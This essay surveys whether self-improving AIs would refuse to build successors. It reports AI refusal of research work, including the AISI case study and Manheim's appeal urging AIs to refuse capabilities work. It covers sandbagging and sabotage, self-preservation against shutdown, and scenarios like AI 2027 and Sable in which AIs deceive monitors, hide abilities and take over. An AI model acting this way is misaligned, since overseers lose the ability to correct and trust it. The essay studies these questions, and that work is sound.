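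The reason is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns to pursue something that only correlated with reward during training. Salib cites a 2022 experiment in which Langosco and colleagues rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key helped the AI earn more reward. The researchers then put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, and it still collected every key before opening the last chest. Salib compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but few of us would agree to starve in exchange for descendants who were 20% more fertile.

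In Salib's example, an AI is rewarded for making paperclips and learns to make them by bending metal. Because bending reliably led to reward, the AI comes to value bending for its own sake. It then uses the same objective function to train a more capable AI, which finds that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting. If the old AI bends 1,000 paperclips a day and the new one casts 5,000, the objective function scores the new AI five times as high, but by the old AI's standard, output has fallen from 1,000 to zero.

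The old AI would have a reason to stop the new one. The new AI would anticipate this, so it would have a reason to destroy the old one first. Salib concludes that the old AI would do better not to build the new one.

An AI can't easily pass on its learned goal instead of its objective function. The objective function is readable code, but the learned goal is spread across billions of numbers in a neural network. To copy that goal reliably, the AI would need to work out from those numbers what it was pursuing. This is the problem of interpretability, which people haven't solved either.

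Salib gives three reasons to expect goal misgeneralisation in capable systems:

- Many goals go along with the intended one in training, so a system is likely to find one of the others first and build on it.
- Concrete goals are easier to plan around. It is much easier to decide what to do in the morning by thinking about food than by thinking about the number of one's descendants.
- Developers discard systems that openly chase the reward signal itself.

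These reasons make an imperfect match between the two AIs' goals likely, but they don't show how bad it would be. In the paperclip example, the mismatch is total. If the new AI instead did ten times as much work as the old one and spent a fifth of it on bending, the old AI would get twice as much bending as before, so it should build the new AI. The case for refusal depends on a near match being almost worthless to the old AI, which may be true of some goals and not of others.

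People also show that understanding a risk doesn't always lead to caution. Many researchers accept that more capable AI is dangerous but continue to build it. Salib attributes this partly to competition, which he thinks AI systems might handle better than people do.

### Improvements that leave goals alone

An AI can become more capable without training a new network. If the theorem-prover moves to chips that are twice as fast, it still runs the same network and has the same goals. It could also rewrite its software to give identical answers with less computation, and for some changes it could prove that the old and new versions were equivalent.

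Salib accepts that faster hardware is a relatively low-risk improvement. But he points out that an AI might have to do many complicated things to get it, such as building a chip factory, which would give people more chances to notice what it was doing. That obstacle is smaller for an AI that can rent chips, or whose developers install new ones every year.

Salib also repeats Bostrom's warning that a very large increase in speed could change how a mind behaves. If a prover ran a thousand times faster, an hour-long experiment would seem to it to take about six weeks, so the prover might turn to problems that need no experiments. That would change its plans, but it isn't obvious that its goals would change too.

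An AI could also run more exact copies of itself, which would start with the same goals. But Salib objects that copies with self-referring goals would compete with one another. He adds that a large group can act in ways none of its members intended, as companies and governments do.

A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, where Salib posted a shorter version of the argument, suggested that an AI could make copies that last only for a short time or a single task and can't copy themselves, so their goals would have little time to drift. The commenter thought an AI facing competition or a threat of shutdown would probably accept the remaining risk. Whether the copies would accept deletion depends on what they want. A copy that only wants a theorem proved can hand over its notes and stop, but one that wants to prove the theorem itself has a reason to resist.

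Other commenters suggested that the prover could use better tools, such as a search engine, a more accurate model of the world, or narrow AIs that it trains for particular jobs. A program that only predicts which experiments will fail, for example, has no goal that could conflict with the prover's.

Posting on the forum as petersalib, Salib agreed with Wei Dai and another commenter that some improvements carry less risk of misalignment, though he thought it hard to be certain which. He made two replies:

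- The safer improvements are less likely to bring a transformative gain in capability.
- They are also not the ones that worry people when humans build AI. For the improvements that do matter, an AI and its human developers still face the same problem.

He suggested that "self-improvement" in his argument should mean changes that could plausibly alter an AI's goals in unplanned ways. An AI that protects its goals would then be wary of self-improvement almost by definition. The growth equations, however, include any gain in research, such as one from faster code, whether or not the change could alter the AI's goals.

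The first reply therefore matters more, and Tadepalli's two-part model gives it some support. In that model, an intelligence explosion requires both efficiency and the share of research tasks that AI can do to rise. Faster chips, better-optimized code and extra copies raise only efficiency. Narrow tools might let AI do some additional tasks, but probably not the ones that need broad judgement.

A prover that allowed itself only safe changes might slow a takeoff without stopping it. In the ten-generation baseline, capability doubles each generation. If safe changes and retraining each contributed a factor of about 1.4 to that doubling, a prover that refused retraining would reach 32 times its starting capability instead of 1,024. This assumes that each generation takes as long as in the baseline, but it would probably take longer because a less capable prover does research more slowly.

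### Whether AIs could align successors more easily than people can

Unlike Salib, *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will. It predicts that they will eventually change themselves freely, perhaps because they become smart enough to understand and edit their own networks, or because they design a new kind of AI that is easier to understand. An AI that could do either would have much less to fear from a successor.

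Even before then, an AI would have some advantages over human developers. It could copy itself, change one copy and compare it with the original. It might also have access to the training process that produced it. Human developers have to make that process produce values they already hold, and they may fail. The AI's own values came from that process, so it could run nearly the same process again and have a fair chance of getting similar values.

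Salib's bending and casting AIs show how this could fail. They had the same objective function, but the more capable one found a strategy that its predecessor hadn't, and came to value the new strategy instead. A small increase in capability is less likely than a large one to uncover a completely different strategy, which favours an AI that improves in small steps.

Improving in small steps carries a different risk, because each version judges the next by its own goals, which may already have shifted. If each version agrees with its successor on 99% of decisions, and the differences never cancel out, the first and eleventh versions agree on only about 90%. After 100 steps, agreement with the first version falls to about 37%. The first version might have refused to start if it had foreseen this result, even though no version would have built a successor that it considered badly misaligned.

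Goal drift could also weaken an AI's motivation to improve itself. An essay in MIT Technology Review suggested that an AI might drift away from its original goals, including the goal of building a more intelligent AI. It compared this to the lack of motivation that people sometimes experience.

A commenter on Salib's post proposed that an AI could make changes gradually, check its goals after each one and restore a backup if they had shifted. Salib replied that the changed AI would want to keep its new goals, so it wouldn't restore the old ones. He agreed that an AI might be able to predict a shift just before it happened and stop, but doubted this would work unless the AI could interpret and closely monitor its own network.

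His reply is right about an AI that edits its only running copy. An AI that tests the changes on a separate copy doesn't depend on that copy's consent, because the original keeps control of the backup. But the original must then judge whether a more capable copy is telling the truth about its goals, and human developers face the same difficulty with AI. This judgment should be easier when the copy is only slightly more capable.

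Another commenter argued that a simple goal would be easier to pass on than a complicated one. If so, an AI that wanted only paperclips could improve itself with confidence, while one that shared the full range of human values would have to be careful. Refusal would then do little to slow the most dangerous AIs and would mainly hold back those we would most trust to improve themselves.

According to a reply in the same discussion, simplicity may not help much, because most of the difficulty lies in getting a successor to adopt any chosen goal reliably, and a list of a thousand requirements may be little harder than a list of a hundred. Salib's argument also implies that a simple objective function doesn't guarantee a simple learned goal. An AI trained to make paperclips could end up with complicated, hard-to-copy preferences about bending, steel and its own machines. The worry about simple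 goals applies mainly to AIs whose designers can write the goal directly into the system, which today's developers can't do with neural networks.

### When an AI gains by changing its goals

An AI usually protects its goal as a means of achieving it, so it may give up part of the goal if it expects to achieve more of it by doing so. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) illustrates this with a story. A paperclip AI improves itself to roughly human level, and its alarmed programmers consider turning it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would know it had no reason to keep the promise once it was strong enough to ignore them. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes.

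Changing its goal can be the better choice for an AI even if the only measure is how many paperclips it makes. Suppose the AI would make 1,000 paperclips if it survived with its old goal, but has only a 10% chance of surviving. Its expected output is 100 paperclips. With the new goal, it would make only 500 if it survived, but a 90% chance of survival would raise its expected output to 450.

Miller and colleagues set out three conditions:

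- The AI expects to do better, by the standard of its old goal, if it changes that goal.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Others can at least partly observe its goals.

They consider the first condition sufficient, but expect it to hold only if the other two do. If nobody can tell the difference, the AI can succeed by keeping its old goal and acting as if it had the new one. But if the programmers can inspect its goals and will switch it off unless they approve of them, no behaviour will work as well as actually changing its goal. The AI in the story considers pretending, but decides that the programmers would be too likely to catch it.

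An AI willing to compromise in this way might also accept a successor with somewhat different goals, which weakens the case for refusal. In the story, the compromise lets the AI keep improving. By the time it is strong enough to impose its will on humanity, it no longer wants to turn people into paperclips.

The third condition is currently hard to meet. An AI can't reliably verify a successor's goals because neural networks are hard to interpret. For the same reason, people couldn't verify that the AI had really changed its own goals. Better interpretability would make successors less risky for the AI, but it would also let people demand a change of goals before allowing the next improvement.

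An AI's incentive to keep its goals also depends on how powerful its rivals are. Miller and colleagues expect an AI far more powerful than any other agent to keep its goals, since it needn't worry about how others treat it. An AI facing a few powerful agents would probably make some changes. Among many equal competitors that are barely surviving, AIs might give up almost all of their original goals and end up nearly alike. A fast takeoff that left one system far ahead would remove most of the pressure to compromise, so the AI would have to make any such changes before it got that far ahead.

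### An AI that captures its reward

A different kind of AI might stop improving itself because it had already achieved its goal. If the theorem-prover's goal were a high score rather than proofs, it could set the score to the maximum and leave it there. Researchers call this wireheading. The AI would then have little reason to build a better successor, which couldn't raise the score any further and might take over the computer that stored it.

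A prover that valued proofs wouldn't do this, because it would recognize that a false score doesn't produce a proof. Salib expects AIs that openly pursue reward to be rare, since developers discard them early in training. But developers may not notice a system that has learned to please its grader, because it could behave well until it was able to take control of the grading.

An AI that had already reached its maximum score might still keep improving itself. If it wanted to keep that score for as long as possible, it would have a reason to prevent interruptions. If the chance of someone switching it off were 5% a year, it could expect about 20 years at the maximum score. If better defences reduced the chance to 1%, it could expect about 100. The AI might therefore seek more capability and resources to protect its score. It would lack this reason only if it gave no weight to the future.

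If a prover stayed at its maximum score without writing any proofs, its developers would probably delete it, fix the scoring and train another. Reward capture would therefore end an intelligence explosion only if it happened to every leading system, or to one that people could no longer replace.

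## How long such a refusal would last

If a theorem-prover refuses to build a successor because it can't trust the successor's goals, its reason to refuse lasts only until it can trust them. Its developers may not wait that long, since they can retrain the prover or use a different one.

### Six possible orders

Salib argued that an AI's willingness to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities:

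- Self-improvement. The AI can build a system more capable than itself.
- Seeing the risk. It understands that it has goals and that a more capable system might have conflicting ones.
- Alignment. It can make a more capable system pursue the goals it chooses.

Leaving aside ties, these abilities can appear in six orders:

| Order of the abilities | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
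| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves itself at first, then pauses until it solves alignment | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves itself to the limit without pausing | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can build a successor | Low |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves itself to the limit as soon as it can | High |
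| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves itself to the limit as soon as it can | High |

Suppose the prover learns to build better provers before it realises that they might not care about theorems. It builds one, which builds another, until some version sees the risk and stops. But if a version solves alignment before any of them sees the risk, none ever has a reason to stop. This is dangerous for people because the AI aligns its successors with its own goals, which people may not share.

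Salib expected a pause to last longer if it began when AI was less capable, because the AI would be less able to solve the alignment problem.

### Why seeing the risk might come first

Salib thought AI systems would most likely become able to see the risk first, then to improve themselves, and then to align the improved systems. He assumed that AI systems have something like general ability and usually solve easier problems before harder ones. As evidence, he noted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 at many tasks and worse at few or none, and that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in the same way.

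An AI can see the risk of improving itself only if it knows that it has goals and that a better system might have different ones. Salib argued that an AI would need the same knowledge to improve itself on purpose, and would also need to know enough machine learning to beat the best existing systems. Alignment looks harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that shares its maker's goals. An AI searching for an aligned successor would probably find several ways to build unaligned ones first.

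Humans fit this ranking too. Most people can understand why a powerful machine with the wrong goals would be dangerous, few can build an AI better than the current best, and nobody has solved alignment.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that an AI must understand its own goals before it can improve itself. Developers can tell it what counts as an improvement by giving it a benchmark to raise. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, tests changes to its own code by experiment, which doesn't require it to understand its goals. Salib called such tools a serious danger but excluded them because his argument concerns AIs that act on their own goals. When developers run the process, an AI could easily improve itself before it understands its goals.

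Salib also considered how dangerous the world would be if other orders turned out to be likely:

| If this were likely | Danger | Why |
|---|---|---|
| See the risk, improve, align | Low | AIs pause at about human level, which gives people time to solve alignment |
| Alignment comes before self-improvement | Low | Alignment would be easier than improving AI, which people can already do |
| Alignment comes before seeing the risk | Low | Alignment would happen without anyone aiming for it |
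| Improve, see the risk, align | Moderate or high | AIs start improving themselves before they have a reason to stop |

Effortless alignment would be good news only if it favoured human values. If each new AI automatically took on the values of whoever built it, an unaligned AI could easily produce loyal successors. Salib found it hard to think of a mechanism that would cause this.

### The forecast of a plateau

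In May 2024, Salib used this ranking to predict that progress will level off for a time when AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say". The AIs would understand the danger of a more capable successor but would not yet know how to align one. People would then have a realistic chance of solving alignment before the AIs did. Salib warned that people could waste this chance by pushing AI past human level themselves, or by letting millions of human-level AIs work together freely.

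By late 2026, the abilities had mostly appeared in the order he expected. GPT-4 could already explain why one AI might fear another, but wasn't very good at machine-learning research. Current models do much of that research, and alignment remains unsolved. Yet progress has sped up, and METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has about doubled.

This is weaker evidence against the forecast than it seems, because developers run the loop and the AIs have had very little influence over it. A model that disliked the next round could refuse to do its part, but models mostly do what their developers ask.

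A model may also be able to state an argument without having any reason to act on it. Salib's argument applies to an AI with goals that a successor might abandon, and tests have found little sign of strong, stable goals of this kind in current models. He also had in mind an AI that could do every cognitive task as well as an average person, and current models have not clearly reached that level.

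A proper test of the forecast would need an AI that understood the risk, couldn't align a successor and had real control over whether to build one. If such an AI built one anyway, that would be strong evidence against the forecast.

### Models that refused research

Some models have already refused to help with AI research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave four models simulated jobs as research assistants inside an AI company and looked for sabotage. The institute found none, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused the work. The older Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 rarely or never did.

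Some of the reasons the models gave resemble Salib's argument. They objected to research that would weaken self-preservation in AI models. They sometimes also objected to helping train themselves, but in those cases they asked for human approval and oversight, which an AI trying to protect its goals from people would have little reason to want.

The researchers also varied whether the model under study was the assistant itself or a different one. This made no difference to the overall refusal rate, although an AI protecting its own goals should object more to changes in itself. Both models refused far more often when the research aimed to change or monitor a model's values and behaviour than when it aimed at an ordinary improvement, such as better maths. These refusals would therefore have held back safety research more than improvements in capability.

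The refusals were also fairly easy to overcome. When a model working with no user tried to finish without doing the task, an automatic message told it to continue, and both models sometimes complied after a few of these messages. In one real project, Sonnet 4.5 refused to help until a researcher added a file explaining why the work was important, but Opus 4.5 refused even with the file.

UK AISI tested four later Claude models in a follow-up and found that the two newest, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, almost never refused to help with safety research. The reluctance lasted for only a few versions, though the rates alone don't show whether Anthropic trained it away on purpose.

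### What a halt does to the timetable

A more determined refusal could delay a takeoff considerably. In the baseline example, ten generations take 28.5 months, so a single two-year halt raises the total to 52.5 months. If the halt comes after the fourth generation, capability stays at 16 times its starting level from month 22.5 to month 46.5. The remaining six generations then take six months, the same as without the halt.

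A halt delays later growth but doesn't slow it. By Ord's theorem, it also can't prevent a vertical asymptote, because a two-year halt would only add two years to the finite time needed to reach the asymptote.

If the AI solves alignment before it would have stopped, it never halts, and the total goes back to 28.5 months. If it solves alignment six months into the halt, the total is 34.5 months.

The length of the halt could depend heavily on when it starts. Suppose that solving alignment takes 24 months for an AI at 16 times the starting capability, and that each doubling of capability halves this time:

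| Halt begins after generation | Capability during the halt | Length of halt in months | Months for ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4× | 96 | 124.5 |
| 4 | 16× | 24 | 52.5 |
| 6 | 64× | 6 | 34.5 |
| 8 | 256× | 1.5 | 30 |

Under these assumptions, an AI delays the takeoff by years if it becomes cautious early and by weeks if it becomes cautious late. Later delays would be longer if alignment research needed slow experiments that a more capable AI couldn't speed up.

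The AI might not wait for a complete solution to alignment. If it has an open-ended goal, building a successor is worthwhile once p × g is above 1, where p is the chance that the successor shares the goal and g is how many times as much it would achieve if it did. Suppose p starts at 26% and alignment research adds one percentage point a month. For a twofold gain, the AI waits about two years, until p passes 50%. For a threefold gain it waits about eight months, and for a fourfold gain it doesn't wait at all. In practice, p might be lower for larger gains, which would lengthen the wait.

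Some forecasters expect shorter delays. *AI 2027 Response* questions whether Agent-4, the AI in the *AI 2027* scenario, would be eager to create its replacement. It gives about a 58% chance that sandbagging or sabotage would cause a delay of at least three months if Agent-4 doubted that it could align the new system well enough. A three-month delay would lengthen the baseline to 31.5 months.

### Whether AIs could hold back together

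A halt by one AI has much less effect if its rivals carry on. Suppose a second developer follows the same baseline three months behind. If the leader's AI stops after its fourth generation, the second developer overtakes it at month 26.5, four months into the halt. The second developer finishes all ten generations at month 31.5, when 15 months of the leader's halt remain.

Salib thought AIs might coordinate better than people, for three reasons:

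- They might be able to show one another their code, and so prove what they plan to do.
- An AI facing an exact copy of itself could partly predict the copy's decision from its own.
- There might be only a few of them. Salib estimated that several dozen human-run laboratories could make new breakthroughs in machine learning, while the first AI able to improve itself would have no rivals to coordinate with.

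The refusal would be much more likely to last if there were only a few AIs. Suppose each AI has a 90% chance of holding back and they decide independently. The chance that all of them hold back is 73% with three AIs, 48% with seven and only 4% with thirty. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a fictional scenario, begins with a four-way race in early 2027. With four AIs, the chance would be 66%.

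The AIs could also show one another their code, but this is less promising. Salib acknowledged that they would have to understand the code they saw, and most of what matters in a neural network is in its billions of numbers. An AI that could read a rival's goals from those numbers could probably also check a successor's goals. It would then have much less reason to hold back, so the AIs might become able to reach an agreement at about the time they stopped needing one.

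The incentives matter as well. Suppose two AIs each choose whether to hold back or build a successor, and the first AI values the results as follows:

| First AI's choice | Second AI holds back | Second AI builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Build | 6 | 3 |

This is a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best choice if the other player cooperates too. The first AI should hold back if it thinks the second is more than about 43% likely to do the same. If building alone were worth 12 instead of 6, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which building is better whatever the other AI does. Salib suggested that AI development may be closer to a stag hunt, which is somewhat easier to resolve. But as AIs got better at aligning successors, building alone would become more attractive, and the game could turn into a prisoner's dilemma.

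### Manheim's appeal to AI systems

David Manheim argued in 2025 that AIs should refuse to help advance future systems unless the work is mainly about safety. He addressed the argument partly to near-future AI systems and appealed to their own interests.

An AI that speeds up research may still see its company lose the race. If the company wins, it will probably replace the AI with a newer model. The new model is also unlikely to share the AI's goals, since the company will try to give it the company's goals and may fail to do so. Manheim added that the fastest companies will take the least care.

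Manheim argued that even an AI indifferent to its own survival and to humanity should worry, because if people lose control, no particular AI necessarily gains it. Competition could leave all the AIs struggling for resources, which might be almost as bad for them as for people. He allowed for exceptions, such as an AI that values faster progress for its own sake.

He accepted that current models have too little independence for the argument to affect them much. But an AI would need more independence and a better understanding of how other systems behave to do research without supervision, and it would need the same abilities to see why it should refuse.

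The argument about replacement depends on what the AI wants, since a prover that cares only about the proof could accept deletion. The argument about goals is stronger because it applies even to that prover.

One commenter replied to Manheim's post that misaligned AIs would face the same race as people, since each could reason that if it refused, another company's AI would go ahead anyway. A second commenter answered that people keep racing largely because they are unsure how serious the danger is. More capable AIs should be better at judging the danger, so they might find it easier to agree to stop. This would help only if the danger is real and the AIs care about it. Greater certainty also wouldn't remove the temptation to build first if the AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma.

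Another commenter thought the first AI to match top human researchers would probably find ways to improve itself without losing its values. Using only those methods would slow it down, but a lead of a few months might be enough to stay ahead of less careful rivals. If so, a leading AI could keep improving itself cautiously, while an AI in a close race would have more reason to take risks.

Poor treatment could also make AIs less cautious. If a company deletes each model when a better one arrives, a model with a survival drive has little to gain from a pause that only postpones its deletion. It might prefer to gamble that a successor would bring it back. Models might therefore be more cautious at companies that preserve old ones.

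### Games in which AI players refused

Tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems, have produced several refusals. Commenters on Manheim's post described three:

- In one exercise, all the AIs were misaligned, and they refused to start an intelligence explosion because they didn't think they could control the superintelligences it would produce. The commenter who reported this called it one of "our tabletop exercises".
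- In another, an AI working for the Western side kept sandbagging. The other Western players were horrified because they assumed it was misaligned. Its player explained afterwards that it was aligned and had wanted a smooth transition.
- In a game based on *AI 2027*, the US administration took over an American AI company. The company's AI then refused to work on capabilities until people it trusted were in power, though it was willing to sabotage China's progress in the meantime.

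Only the AIs in the first exercise refused for Salib's reason. The American AI refused because it distrusted the people in charge, so new leadership could have ended its refusal at once.

These games are very weak evidence about real AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI in an *AI 2027* exercise with about a dozen people. Each half-hour round stood for a few months. Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values, and the AI ended up putting its own preservation ahead of what was right for humanity. He points out that a real superintelligence would plan better than he could.

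The exercises use dice to set the AI's goals, but which goals training will give an AI is the largest unknown. The human players may also have read the arguments for caution and want to try them out, whereas a trained model may be much more used to following instructions. One commenter thought the exercise they described was unrealistic because it began with an optimistic mix of AI values. Still, the exercises show that people playing an AI can find reasons to refuse, including when the AI is misaligned.

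### What developers could do about a reluctant AI

If a prover refused to build a successor, its company could explain why the work was important, as the researcher did with Sonnet 4.5. It could also give the work to an older model or retrain the prover to comply. Manheim conceded that companies could keep trying until they succeeded, or punish refusal.

A company could also train several candidate models and use one that is willing to build a successor. If one candidate in five would agree, a company that trained ten would have an 89% chance of getting at least one willing model. If finding that model took three months, the baseline would take 31.5 months, compared with 52.5 months under a two-year refusal.

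Retraining might not work reliably. A commenter on Manheim's post argued that if an AI can tell training tasks from real work, it may learn to comply only in training. Another pointed out that an AI sufficiently aware of its situation wouldn't refuse openly, because developers would train the next version not to. It might deliberately underperform instead, and its developers might conclude that ideas were getting harder to find. If this doubled the length of the last six generations in the baseline, the total would rise by six months to 34.5 months.

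Salib went further and suggested that a few AIs might secretly sabotage human research on more capable systems. They would have reason to, since a new system could threaten them and its developers would probably stop running the old ones. But they would have to avoid detection for as long as the halt lasted. Companies already monitor their AI agents, and one commenter noted that methods for catching sandbagging on safety research could also catch it on capabilities research. An irresponsible company could use those methods to force reluctant AIs to work.

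Selection could also change what AIs believe. A commenter suggested that AIs would come under pressure to believe whatever made them productive. For example, they might believe that existing alignment techniques would probably work on their successors. An AI with that belief could explain the risk well and still judge it to be small in its own case. It would then behave like an AI that had learned to improve itself before it could recognize the risk. Salib rated that order of events as moderately or highly dangerous.

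Developers would then lose a useful warning. If a prover refuses because it can't verify what its successor will want, the developers probably can't verify it either. One commenter doubted that companies would listen to an AI that advised them to slow down, since they would badly want to continue and its best arguments might be hard for people to follow. Training the AI to stop objecting would restart the loop without making the successor's goals any easier to check.

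## What each assumption implies for humanity

If an AI refuses to build a successor, people have more time, but so does the AI. If the theorem-prover can't trust a better prover, it might wait for its developers to replace it, or it might try to stop them. An AI that can align its successors can build them without waiting, and an AI without drives has no reason to resist being replaced.

The table compares these cases, using speeds from the ten-generation baseline. Where the AI has drives, they are assumed to conflict with what people want.

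| | No drives | Drives, and can align successors | Drives, but can't align successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who steers | Whoever controls the developers | The AI, through successors that share its goals | Nobody securely, since the AI and its developers pull in different directions |
| Likely speed | 28.5 months in a race, 55.5 with three-month waits | 28.5 months, even with waits if the AI can evade them | 52.5 months if the AI halts for two years, 31.5 if developers find a willing model in three months |
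| Main danger | A few people seize power, criminals misuse AI, or people gradually lose influence | People permanently lose control to ever more capable AIs | The AI takes power at its present level, or developers force it to build something nobody can control |
| What could stop it | An order from the developers, or a law that binds them | Catching the AI before it designs the next generation | Monitoring, shutdown and limits on compute, while the AI is still weak enough |

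Salib rated the danger as low if an AI becomes cautious before it can improve itself, but that rating depends on what the AI does while it waits.

### An AI that can align its successor

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses each of its AIs to develop the next. By September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, which improve algorithms about 50 times as fast as people could without AI.

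OpenBrain has trained Agent-4 mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and only a little to be honest. Agent-4 ends up with drives to continue AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. It gives almost no weight to what people want.

Large groups of Agent-4 copies have a drive to preserve themselves, but a single copy does not, because copies start and stop all the time in ordinary research. The groups develop this drive for much the same reasons as human organisations. Surviving helps a group achieve its other goals, and groups that don't try to survive tend to lose out to those that do. If real systems developed drives this way, shutdown tests on one copy at a time, such as those on Gemini, could miss them.

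Agent-4 holds back research that would lead to its replacement. It also plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the Spec, OpenBrain's written rules for its AIs. An older model, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4's network improves its work on some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been doing them badly on purpose. A committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings.

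In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 faces the problem Salib described. It starts out knowing little more than people do about how AI goals work, and its own drives conflict. But its 300,000 copies, now running at 60 times human speed, can do the work of 18 million researchers. It also gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, so it doesn't have to settle what it wants.

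Agent-5 wins the trust of the company and the government, in a slow version of Bostrom's treacherous turn. It then secretly makes a deal with its Chinese rival, which is also misaligned. The two AIs design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which both governments believe will serve their people. In 2030, when robots can run the economy without human help, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

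Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, discussed these choices in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Lifland thought Agent-4 could succeed where people fail because it puts at least 1,000 times as much thought into the problem. It may also have an easier task, since training has already produced its goals once. But Lifland recalled giving the particular kind of goals in the story only a 10% or 20% probability, and put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, since keeping people alive would require very little of it.

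### The branch in which people intervene

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 coordinate. Researchers then question isolated older copies about the same past work, and because the copies can't agree on a story, their lies contradict each other. The researchers work out that Agent-4 has learned to understand neural networks and has been hiding its methods to use them to align the next AI to itself. OpenBrain shuts it down and brings back Agent-3.

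The next model, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it reasons in plain English, so it can't plot without people noticing. Reasoning in English also limits it to speeding up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Researchers use Safer-1 to develop Safer-2, which is aligned and also has readable reasoning, and each model then helps to check the next. Safer-4 reaches superintelligence in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending.

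This ending depends on Agent-4 letting people shut it down and on alignment being solvable within months, both of which would be lucky. Lifland said on AXRP that the team tried to write a version that would still end well if alignment took longer, but couldn't find a politically realistic way to do it. The AI Futures Project later published a variant in which two American rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain, and which drops the assumption that Agent-4 wouldn't resist being shut down. According to Lifland, an AI in that story arranges for China to steal it.

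### Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a different story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In it, a company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours to work on difficult maths problems. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a guide to a video version of the story, quotes the book's main steps.

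Sable thinks in strings of numbers instead of words, and it produces over a trillion of them in this run. If each were worth one English word, a person would need about 14,000 years to think them all. Sable's way of thinking changes so much that a safeguard that worked on earlier models doesn't trigger.

Sable also knows that Galvanic will train it on its answers the next day. While solving some of the problems, it repeats the thoughts it wants its future versions to have, so that training will strengthen those thoughts. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis but doesn't, because a proof would attract attention.

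Sable gains power while it still can't build a smarter AI that it trusts to share its goals. It works around this in two ways. When Galvanic makes a smaller model from Sable, copies of Sable break in and replace that model's weights with ones Sable has chosen. Sable also builds versions of itself, including one for biomedicine, that are smarter in one narrow field but damaged so that they follow orders. A pandemic follows in several waves.

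These specialists are similar to the AIs Gans thought a paperclip AI could safely switch on. They also show a limit of building AI without drives, because a system that only follows orders is as dangerous as whoever gives them, and here another AI gives the orders.

In the video version, Sable thinks in words, runs as separate copies and retrains its own weights directly. AI in Context made these changes partly to show that the danger doesn't require a major breakthrough in design. But the changes make the successor problem more pressing, since an AI that retrains itself risks changing the goals it is trying to protect.

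### Whether taking power is easier than safe self-improvement

Sable's story assumes that an AI could take power before it could safely improve itself. One reason to believe this is that people have often seized power with only human abilities, but nobody has ever aligned a mind smarter than their own. An AI good at hacking, persuasion and planning could have most of the skills for a takeover while aligning a successor was still an open research problem.

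The AI Futures Project adds some support. In its scenario, Agent-5 is far better than any human at politics, but the group thinks the story would work as written if Agent-5 had only the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist.

Taking power first would also remove the deadline for building a successor. Suppose the theorem-prover thinks a successor built today would have a 20% chance of sharing its goals. If the theorem-prover controlled the world's computers, nobody could hurry or replace it, and years of study might raise that chance to 90%. If a failed attempt to take power would leave it no chance of building a successor that shares its goals, taking power first is better than building one today when the attempt has more than about a 22% chance of success.

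But a takeover has obstacles that research doesn't. Chips need electricity, repairs and replacements, and for now people provide all of them. Agent-5 could attempt an open coup in December 2027 but decides not to because people might still shut it down. Consensus-1 waits until 2030 to be sure that it can survive without people. Lifland described another story in which an AI gets around this dependence by starting a pandemic and giving vaccines only to countries that agree to help it. That plan would need many things to go right, and a failure would probably expose the AI.

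An AI with broad skills and wide access could therefore be dangerous even if it had stopped improving. This is less likely to be true of a prover in a closely monitored laboratory, which might be unable to align a successor or take power. A pause helps people most in that situation, but only if they keep the AI in the laboratory. Giving a stalled AI control of the company's computer security, as OpenBrain does with Agent-4, would make it easier for the AI to take power without making self-improvement safer.

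### Changing the assumption about drives

Removing the AI's drives changes some parts of these stories completely and others hardly at all:

| Event | If the AI had no drives |
|---|---|
| China steals one of OpenBrain's models and the race tightens | Still happens |
| AI makes research about 50 times as fast | Still happens, perhaps slightly faster because the AI holds nothing back |
| Agent-5 serves Agent-4 | Doesn't happen |
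| Both countries let AI build robots and weapons | Probably still happens, because each country fears the other |
| Consensus-1 kills almost everyone | Happens only if someone orders it |
| A small committee controls superintelligence | Still happens |
| Sable hides its ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis | Doesn't happen |
| Sable builds obedient specialists | Happens only if someone asks for them |

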